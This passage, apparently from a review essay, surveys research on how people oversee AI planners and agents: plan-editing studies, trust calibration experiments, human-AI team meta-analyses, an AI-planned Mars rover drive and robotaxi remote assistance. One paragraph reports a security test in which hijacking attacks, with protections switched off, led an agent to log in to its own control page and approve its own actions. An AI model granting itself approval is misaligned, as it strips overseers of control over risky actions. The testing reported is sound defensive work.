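A separate question about trust in the execution avoids this problem because the answers are compared with the actual result. Calibration was better, at 0.64 to 0.66, but checking made no significant difference. On the trip task, 63% of participants who neither edited nor checked misjudged the result. People with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging its results.

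Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. People who edited were less confident in the plans, and people who checked were less confident in the execution. He and colleagues paid participants who did both for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour. Lower confidence would be useful if it made people warier of bad plans in particular, but there is no sign of that in the calibration scores.

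### Joint planning with later agents

Participants in this experiment ran errands for an imaginary user, so they had no preferences or private knowledge to add to the plan. Later studies gave participants more opportunity to add both. Mozannar and colleagues watched and interviewed twelve people using Magentic-UI for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Three complained that the agent had not acted on their changes, so an edit that improves the written plan does not always change what the agent does.

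The same people wanted to approve payments and other risky actions, but six of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted the option to suggest an alternative, besides accepting or rejecting an action.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system that lets people switch between planning and execution, which He and colleagues' participants could not do. The agent writes its plan into the user's document, and the user can edit any step, take it over, correct its output or run it again. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one open question from their own projects and an ordinary chat window for another. Both used the same agent, based on GPT-4o.

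The researchers edited 28 of the 86 plan steps and took over or handed back 15. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than chat (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), and nobody rated chat easier to steer. They also spent less of the session passively inspecting output (34%, compared with 54% with chat) and more of it correcting output (15%, compared with 3%). But they did not find Cocoa significantly more useful, or significantly easier or harder to use.

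Greater control therefore did not clearly produce better results, at least in the participants' own judgment. The study did not measure quality independently, as He and colleagues did with their plan scores, so the edits could have helped, harmed or made no difference. One participant did get a more relevant final result by changing and rerunning a paper search midway, after seeing the first results. Seven of the sixteen participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects, and all seven found it helpful for finding and combining research papers.

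To estimate how much a knowledgeable user could add, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the person with a language model. They tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks involve searching the web, reading files and writing code. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck and give an answer if the agent had none.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed |
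|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A more capable model (o4-mini) | 42.6% |
| The same model as the agent (GPT-4o), with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% |

The simulated user's knowledge of the task helped more than greater ability did, which fits the argument that people help most when they know something the planner does not. The agent asked the well-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues regard the gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. That seems optimistic, because the simulated user's notes came from someone who had already solved the task, and they often contained the answer. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for most of the 21.6-point gain. It also had no reason to delete correct steps for looking untidy, as He and colleagues' participants did.

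Mozannar and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could hijack the agent, for example with a web page containing hidden instructions. None of their 24 attacks worked with the normal protections, which included human approval and isolation from the user's files and accounts. When the researchers switched protections off, they could get the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. We can't tell from this test how much human approval helped and how much isolation did, but approval offers little protection if the agent can grant it to itself.

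### Finding errors in finished work

The same twelve Magentic-UI users often failed to notice the agent's mistakes. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the right answer.

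A second study by the same team tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations suggest that the design mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, much as participants in the study by He and colleagues had trusted tidy plans.

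The team then built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on twelve new people, using answers from GPT-5, a leading model at the time. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference that could easily be chance. With the new interface, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who missed one were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

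The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. They missed almost half of the errors even though a better model had produced the answers and they could search the web freely.

Other recent work also suggests that showing people more of an agent's actions does not by itself help them correct problems. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions people saw more than it affected their ability to correct them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in interviews and observation of twelve people that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not recognise them as they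 happen. Its main experiment gave 36 people a coding agent whose work was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing. Comparing the two kinds of bad work is valuable because only a visible failure signals that the user should look more closely.

### When pairs do better than either alone

He and colleagues had no group that did the tasks without an agent, so their results can't show whether people would have done better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons.

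To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. On the measures the experimenters chose, pairs did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs. If chance affects both scores, choosing the higher one afterwards tends to favour a lucky result, and an organisation may not know in advance which will be better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

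The relative ability of the person and the AI made the largest difference:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same kind of interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI's advice. If so, when an AI becomes better than people at a task, they have fewer errors to correct and find it harder to tell when to overrule it.

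It is unclear how far this applies to plans. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is closer to approving a plan than to editing one. Editing is more like the open-ended tasks, where human-AI pairs did better, but only 34 of the 370 comparisons came from such tasks. The results of He and colleagues are a reason not to assume that plan editing has the same advantage.

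Another concern is that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly involved systems that sort items into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same team's larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again found that people paired with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gain over people alone was 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

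Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful explanation for the original result, which is that participants had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice.

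Pairs tended to do better when people received this feedback, especially if the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set had varied only the feedback, so the difference may have other causes, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Feedback could still plausibly help people who work with planning agents. Someone who books trips with the same agent every week could learn that it tends to choose the first route it finds. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had one chance to discover this.

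Dividing the work in advance might avoid some of these problems, because the person would no longer have to decide case by case whether to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI beforehand. The pairs performed better by 0.22 on average, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

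## Experiments on how oversight affects trust

A person's trust in a planner can change when they adjust its plan, correct it, read the reasons for it or approve it, and that trust affects how closely they check the next plan. Researchers have found several ways to make people trust or use automated systems more, but they have much less evidence on how to help people recognise when that trust is justified.

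### Measuring trust and reliance

Many of these experiments take their idea of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which limits trust to situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system for things it does badly, and too little leads to disuse, in which they ignore a system that would have helped.

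Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. For example, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people how much they agreed that a system performed reliably, that its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. Other studies use 12 or 14 questions, or a single rating, so we can't compare scores across studies.

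The simplest measure of reliance is how often people accept what the system produces. Accuracy of acceptance goes further by counting how often people accept good output and reject bad output. These measures can diverge. Suppose a planner makes 100 plans, 80 of them good, and three people review them:

| Reviewer | Plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 |
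| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 68 on average |
| Accepts the good plans and rejects the bad | 80 | 100 |

Two of these reviewers accept exactly as many plans as the planner gets right, and both might say they trust it about 80% of the time. But one can tell good plans from bad, while the other guesses and does worse than the person who accepts every plan. An experiment that measures only average trust or average acceptance would not show this difference.

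### Control over the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Most of their participants were willing to rely on the algorithm before they had seen it perform. This may partly explain why people in the 2015 factory experiment, who had little chance to see the robot make a mistake, preferred to let it allocate the work.

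Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more if they had some control over its output. In the first study, 288 people predicted 20 school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

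When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

In a second study with 816 people, more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them made almost no difference. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not change its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. People who chose the model did not use all the freedom they had; those with a limit of 10, for example, adjusted the forecasts by 5 on average.

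A third study, with 818 people, let participants choose a method again after they had made one round of forecasts and learned how accurate it was. Their average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in ability. But the researchers randomly assigned people the option of either limited or free adjustment, and those with the limited option also did better overall.

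Giving people limited control was useful here because it persuaded them to use a model that was better than they were. Their adjustments achieved very little. Someone who knew which forecasts were wrong could have removed much of the error with changes of up to 10 percentiles, but people who made such changes did not do significantly better than people who left the model's forecasts unchanged. There was no sign that people could tell good forecasts from bad.

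None of the studies tested a model that performed worse than the participants, so it is unclear whether a little control would make people equally willing to adopt a bad one. This is a serious concern for planning systems, because a dispatcher who can move each delivery by five minutes may feel in charge of the schedule but be unable to fix it if the planner has sent the wrong truck. In a supplementary study, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and of an algorithm's from 46% to 69%, so the effect is not specific to machines.

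Having control early also made some people more willing to give it up later. In the third study, 30% of those who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had started without control. However, the people who started without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not yet found out how inaccurately they forecast.

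### Correcting the system's mistakes

In an experiment published in 2020, Honeycutt's team found that people who corrected a system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not the system improved. The 2026 paper extends that experiment and adds two more to find out when correcting mistakes has this effect.

In the extended experiment, 107 people checked 90 pictures in which an AI system had supposedly marked every human face with a box. The system was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Some people only said whether each picture was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their answers, although it never did.

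People who redrew the boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed than people who only judged the pictures. Whether they believed it was learning made no significant difference. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that giving feedback lowered trust, but the trust scores in this experiment did not differ significantly between the groups, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline. The experiment also reused data from two groups in the 2020 study, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result.

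The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was again right 80% of the time and showed the five words that most influenced each choice. Some people gave the program no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also picked better words. How much feedback people gave had no significant effect on their trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

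In all three experiments, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%, but people's estimates of it drifted over time, falling for the faces and rising for the textbook passages. More time with a system therefore did not reliably give people a stable view of it, even though they judged every output themselves. A running count of right and wrong results might help, but these experiments did not test one.

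Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so redrawing the box calls attention to a clear error. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the program to choose as the user would. But the textbook program also explained its choices and the face detector did not, so the experiments can't separate the effect of subjectivity from that of the explanations.

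Subjectivity also doesn't explain the forecasting studies well, since every student had one true score and control still made people more willing to use the model. A more likely explanation is that people who redrew boxes could see the mistakes as they worked. They spent much of their time on obvious failures, while forecasters adjusted the numbers without knowing which were wrong. If this explanation is right, a worker who has to deal with every part the robot drops may come to underrate the robot, while a worker who adjusts tomorrow's schedule may not underrate the system that produced it.

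### Explanations and revisions

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured both how people rated their trust in planners and how accurately they decided which plans to accept. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planner, which searches systematically for the shortest valid sequence of moves. The others came from a language model, GPT-4o, either alone, with an explanation, or with the chance to have part of the plan rewritten.

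Each person judged two plans from each of the four planners, rating their trust on a seven-point scale before and after an intervention. For the classical planner and the plain language model, the intervention was learning whether the plan was correct. The researchers arranged for all the classical planner's plans to be correct and half of the language model's to be wrong.

| Planner | Trust before | Trust after | Correct decisions |
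|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 5.7 | 6.3 | 88% |
| Language model | 4.0 | 3.9 | 76% |
| Language model with explanation | No significant difference from plain model | No significant difference from plain model | 88% |
| Language model with revision | 4.1 | 4.5 | 69% |

Correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. People trusted the classical planner more even before they learned whether the current plan was right. This may be partly because they rated plans in pairs and already knew the first plan's result when they rated the second. But they also decided correctly on 76% of the plain language model's plans without being told the answer, so they could often spot the bad ones. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could barely spot bad plans, and editing the plans did not improve their calibration. The difference may come from the tasks, since moving balls between rooms follows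 a few simple rules that anyone can check, and booking a trip does not.

Explanations significantly raised the share of correct decisions, from 76% to 88%, while barely changing trust. The increase may not mean that people judged the plans better, because they learned from the explanation whether a plan was correct before accepting or rejecting it, for example that it was wrong because the robot had failed to move a ball. With the plain model, they had to decide before learning whether the plan was correct.

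The gain may therefore show only that people do better when they are told the answer. It is more surprising that they still got 12% of these decisions wrong. The researchers had also written the explanations themselves, and a real planner that could identify its own mistakes so reliably could fix them. In a fairer test, the explanations would give the planner's reason for choosing each step without saying whether it was right, and people would decide at the same point in every condition.

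The pattern was the opposite when people had the chance to revise a plan. Their trust was slightly higher and their decisions were slightly worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with two plans per person the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected, although the same model wrote both versions. If larger studies confirm the pattern, that would be a strong reason to have something other than the planner check its revisions.

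### Seeing the recommendation first

People whose trust in a program matches its accuracy may still judge its plans badly. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman asked people to check a program's allocation of long-distance delivery trucks in four scenarios. The program's accuracy ranged from 100% down to 40%. People trusted it less when it was less accurate, but they also checked its work less accurately whenever its accuracy was below 100%.

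Frame and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on the program's answer, meaning that their own judgement stayed too close to the first solution they saw. That is plausible, but at least part of the drop has a simpler explanation. A checker who approves everything makes no mistakes when the recommendations are perfect, but has to find the errors when they aren't. Because every scenario came with a recommendation, the study can't show how well people would have done without one.

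The forecasting studies show more clearly how strongly a model's answer can pull people toward it. In the first study, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own were an average of 8.2 percentiles away from it, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Some of this pull is sensible use of good advice, and it improved accuracy because the model forecast better than the people did. If a truck allocation were flawed, the same pull would make a person checking it more likely to leave the errors in.

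One remedy would be to ask people for their own plan before showing them the program's. This protects their independence but takes time, about five minutes for the 16-task factory schedule. A quicker version might ask only for the most important decision, such as which truck should take the urgent load.

Frame and colleagues also compared ways of explaining how the program worked. People understood a simple written explanation best, trusted it most and preferred it to a flowchart or annotated tables. But an explanation that people prefer may not help them find errors. People who reported more experience with route planning and AI checked the allocations less accurately, so expert reviewers may miss errors too.

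### Ease of use

Astronauts currently follow a schedule prepared by a large team on the ground. On distant missions, where messages take a long time to arrive, they may have to rearrange it themselves. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski studied trust in Playbook, NASA's software for rearranging schedules. The user drags activities onto a timeline, and Playbook highlights any that break a constraint.

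Thirty-one people either scheduled 24 activities from a list or rearranged an existing schedule, in nine trials each. They gave Playbook an average trust score of 5.9 out of 7. The score did not correlate significantly with their general tendency to trust machines, their confidence with technology, their workload or their scheduling experience. It did correlate with their ratings of the software's attractiveness (0.69), dependability (0.67) and efficiency (0.64), and less strongly with their ratings of how easy it was to understand (0.41).

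The link between trust and dependability is unsurprising, since the trust questionnaire also includes a question on whether the system is dependable. The link with attractiveness is more worrying, because a pleasant screen does not make a schedule safer. People also filled in both questionnaires at the end, so a good overall impression could have raised every score.

The results don't support Marquez and colleagues' suggestion that user-friendly features could calibrate trust in more automated versions of Playbook. The software worked equally reliably throughout, so the experiment could not show whether people would have trusted it less if it had missed a broken constraint. Good design may well help people notice such problems, but it could also make them trust a bad planner. Playbook also leaves the planning to the user and only checks the result, which requires less trust than accepting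 a complete schedule from a machine.

### How trust changes during a mission

Most of these experiments measured trust once or a few times, but a supervisor's trust can rise and fall within minutes. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, built a computer model of this process for the same simulated fleet that Cummings and colleagues had used. Its main loop works as follows:

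1. The operator expects the fleet to search at a certain speed and notices its actual speed after a delay.
2. The model calculates the gap between them as a share of the expected speed.
3. As the gap grows, the planner seems less capable. The drop is steepest around a particular size of gap.
4. Trust moves gradually towards this perceived capability. For example, if trust is at 80%, perceived capability is at 40% and trust closes a fifth of the difference each minute, it falls to 72% after one minute and about 66% after two.
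5. An operator with less trust orders more searches, which changes the fleet's speed and starts the loop again.

In a second loop, operators adjust their expectations to what they see. Suppose they expect the fleet to search 4 map cells per second and it searches only 3, a gap of 25%. If they lower their expectation to 3.2, the gap shrinks to about 6%. Their trust can then recover even though the fleet is no faster. In a third loop, operators who intervene too much become overloaded, and their interventions help less.

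Clare fitted the model to earlier missions and estimated that the planner alone searched 2.9 cells per second. The average operator added 0.7 cells per second and the best group added 2, while the worst group reduced the speed by 0.5. The average operator covered 61.7% of the area and the best group 76.6%, compared with 56.2% for an operator who accepted every plan. The earlier 50% result came from a selected group, but these figures suggest that a typical operator improved the search by about a tenth.

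The best operators were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules, and Clare used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust. The planner looked only a few steps ahead, so operators who recognised this weakness had good reason to order more searches. But the missions can't show that lower trust caused the better results, since skilled operators may have been quicker to see what was wrong.

To test the cause, Clare tried to change people's trust before they started. Each of the 48 participants saw positive comments about the planner, negative comments or no comments, then ran two 20-minute missions. During the missions, the positive group's trust ratings were 24% higher than the negative group's, but a longer questionnaire at the end showed no significant difference. In the analysis of all participants, the area searched did not differ significantly between the groups at any point.

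The negative comments may even have done harm. Operators wrongly destroyed a target in 14 missions, 11 of them in the negative group. That group also answered some messages more slowly, which suggests they had less attention to spare. Lower trust in the search planner may have been appropriate but still have made the operators' other work harder.

The result that attracted attention came from the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly. Gamers in the negative group searched about 10% more area than gamers in the positive group, and *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a journal article on the experiment, presents this as evidence that lowering gamers' trust improves performance. But the comparison is between only five people in one group and six in the other, and in the thesis the difference was not significant at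 the usual threshold (*p* = 0.086). Clare also decided to analyze gamers separately after finding that they used the interface differently and that one of the other conditions had more of them by chance. A new experiment should test the idea before anyone uses it to train operators.

Clare also tried to influence operators with a line on their screens that supposedly showed how well earlier operators had done. A high line was meant to make them less satisfied with the planner and more active, but it mostly frustrated them. Their confidence in their own performance was 30% lower than with a low line, while trust, interventions and the area searched did not change significantly.

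More recent work tries to estimate people's trust while they work, so that they would not have to keep reporting it. In Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused to prompt them after 45 seconds without a report.

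The resulting model predicts trust mainly from how well the robots are doing, with a separate part that links trust to the person's interventions. In simplified form, it is:

Next trust = *A* × current trust + *B* × recent performance + *G*

Recent performance is measured by comparing the latest rate of finding survivors with the longer-term rate. The values of *A*, *B* and *G* differ for good and bad performance, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

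Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with fairly balanced reactions, although in the fitted model a shortfall still moved their trust almost three times as much as an equal improvement. About 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", slow to lose trust and quick to regain it. When they tested the models on a second session, each group's model had a smaller worst-case error than a single model for everyone.

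The pessimistic group's value of *B* is negative, however, which means that good performance slightly lowers their predicted trust. Some people may react that way, but it seems more likely that something other than the robots' success was driving their ratings. The system would also need some ratings from a new user before it could assign them to a group.

Williams and colleagues hope that a system could eventually use such estimates to guide a supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. To do that, the system would also have to assess its own reliability in the current situation. A planner that misses a fault in its own model could correctly detect the supervisor's distrust and then try to restore trust when the distrust is justified.

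### From laboratory trust to use at work

Even in the laboratory, trust explains only part of what people do. In Clare's analysis of the earlier missions, operators who were less satisfied with the planner ordered more searches, but the correlation was only −0.39. In the experiment with 48 people, delaying information about the fleet's performance reduced the share of unknown targets that operators correctly relabelled from 71% to 53%, but did not significantly change their trust ratings.

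At work, the link is probably weaker still. Someone may accept a plan they distrust because the shift is starting, or reject a good one because they will take the blame if it fails. The growing use of automatic approval for coding agents suggests that convenience matters too. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and participants had little at stake, with bonuses of 50 cents to a dollar in the larger forecasting studies. The effect of Clare's comments had faded by the end of the experiment, so first impressions may not last for months.

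Surveys of professionals suggest that reluctance to use algorithms exists outside the laboratory. In one cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make predictions. But such surveys don't show that distrust was the reason, or that giving professionals a little control would reduce their reluctance. The forecasting studies did not test professional forecasters, who may make more useful adjustments because they may know things the model leaves out.

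Laboratory ratings are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how people will use them. To check whether its operators' trust is calibrated, an organisation could occasionally give them a plan with a known fault, in a simulation or with safeguards, and record whether they accept it. It would also need to include sound plans that look unusual, because otherwise an operator who rejects every plan would get a perfect score.

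## Field reports from Mars rovers and driverless cars

People who oversee Mars rovers and driverless cars are responsible for machines whose mistakes can end a mission or kill someone. Most evidence about their work comes from interviews, company statements and accident investigations. These sources can show in detail how a human check worked or failed in one case, but they rarely show what would have happened without it. They also rarely show how often checks fail, because few organisations publish the number of uneventful cases.

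### How a rover team plans a day

A radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that is about to hit a rock. The team has to do its checking before it sends the plan. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, describe three plans, each more detailed than the one before:

1. The strategic plan sets milestones for the next two or three months, using averages such as how far the rover can drive in a day.
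2. The long-term plan covers the next three to five sols, or Martian days, with better estimates of the available resources.
3. The tactical plan defines every activity for the next planning cycle, usually one sol.

The tactical plan starts from the long-term plan and the latest data from the rover. Scientists propose observations, such as a photograph of a particular rock from a particular angle. Engineers simulate these to find out which are feasible and how many will fit. The team compares the options on a timeline until it agrees on priorities. Engineers then translate the plan into commands.

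On some missions, software has also proposed the schedule. For Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, NASA used a mixed-initiative planner called MAPGEN. It proposed times for the requested activities, following the mission's rules and staying within the rover's resources. When a person moved one activity, MAPGEN adjusted others to keep the plan valid.

Chan and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on the Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. They found that scientists start with rough estimates of what they could observe rather than a complete goal, and work out what they want as new data arrive and engineers tell them what each option would require. Months after operations had begun, the missions also created liaison roles because scientists and engineers were struggling to understand each other. About 40% of the interview quotes the researchers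 analysed were about helping the two groups understand each other.

In the factory and drone experiments, a person could help by knowing something that the planner's model lacked. Here, the reason to involve people is that the scientists don't fully know what they want until they have seen and argued over some alternatives. Chan and colleagues object that research on autonomous planning often assumes a perfectly formulated goal at the outset. A planner that treated the scientists' first request as final could produce an excellent plan for a goal they would have dropped after discussing it.

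The interviews are weaker evidence that all this discussion is necessary. Seven of the ten people had coordination roles, so they were likely to consider coordination important. The researchers also relied on what people said about planning instead of watching them plan, and had no faster process to compare with theirs.

### The first rover drives planned by a language model

Perseverance's human drivers plan a route by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover can steer around obstacles between waypoints by itself, but it can't see far enough to plan the whole route. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025 for which Claude, a language model from Anthropic, chose the waypoints instead.

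Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path for the Perseverance rover. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

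Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes to the routes. In a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, the drivers divided the route more precisely because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. NASA JPL does not mention any changes and states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that Claude had not seen the ground photographs.

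If Anthropic's account is right, the human check helped because the drivers had information that the planner lacked. Giving Claude the photographs might remove the need for that correction. But there would still be a good case for a human check, because a bad route can strand a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009. In the review formula, a loss that large can justify a check even if very few routes are bad.

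Two successful drives are weak evidence that the planner is reliable. Even if half its routes failed, it would succeed twice in a row one time in four. The engineers also corrected the routes before the rover drove them, so we don't know whether the originals would have worked. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, according to the company that makes it. That estimate may not include the time for review.

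### How a driverless car gets help

A driverless car in traffic can't wait for people to meet and plan its next move, but it can contact a person in an operations centre if it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. This is called remote assistance. Unlike in remote driving, the person gives information or advice while the car continues to control its own steering and brakes.

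Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the US, explained its process in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. It works roughly as follows:

1. The car sends a request when more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone.
2. The system assigns the request to an available helper with the right certification. Helpers do not watch particular cars between requests.
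3. The car continues to assess the situation, and in most cases resolves the question before the helper answers.
4. Otherwise, the helper answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
5. The car uses the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. The helper returns to the pool.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. On average, they gave advice "a matter of seconds" after a request. By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to recall filings cited by FutureSearch. With the same 70 helpers, that would be one for every 64 cars, but Waymo had told the senator that it would adjust staffing as the need for help changed.

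These ratios do not show how busy the helpers are, because that also depends on how often the cars request help. Seven companies replied to Senator Edward J. Markey's questions, but none disclosed that frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen substantially.

The senator's report focuses more on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. Among the companies that disclosed it, average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for helpers in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That matters for Tesla, which allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. When a stationary car needs an answer, a tenth of a second matters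 much less than how quickly and correctly the helper responds.

Systems differ in what they do when nobody responds. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a sensible fallback if the truck has somewhere to pull over.

A quick answer can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still picking up children,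 but hit nobody.

Companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car can reject an answer only if it has good enough evidence that the answer is wrong, and this car had asked because it was unsure. The protection is therefore weakest when the car most needs help. In terms of the review formula, the helper spoiled a good plan, because the car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was.

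The senator's report raises the possibility that the helper had no US driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff in the Philippines, but the NTSB places this helper in Michigan. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the incident is not evidence that an ordinary driver would have done better. It does show that having a person answer the question does not guarantee safety.

### The San Francisco power cut

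On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to cross. The company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these requests as a precaution when it was first deploying its cars.

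The arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. Helpers took longer to respond, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

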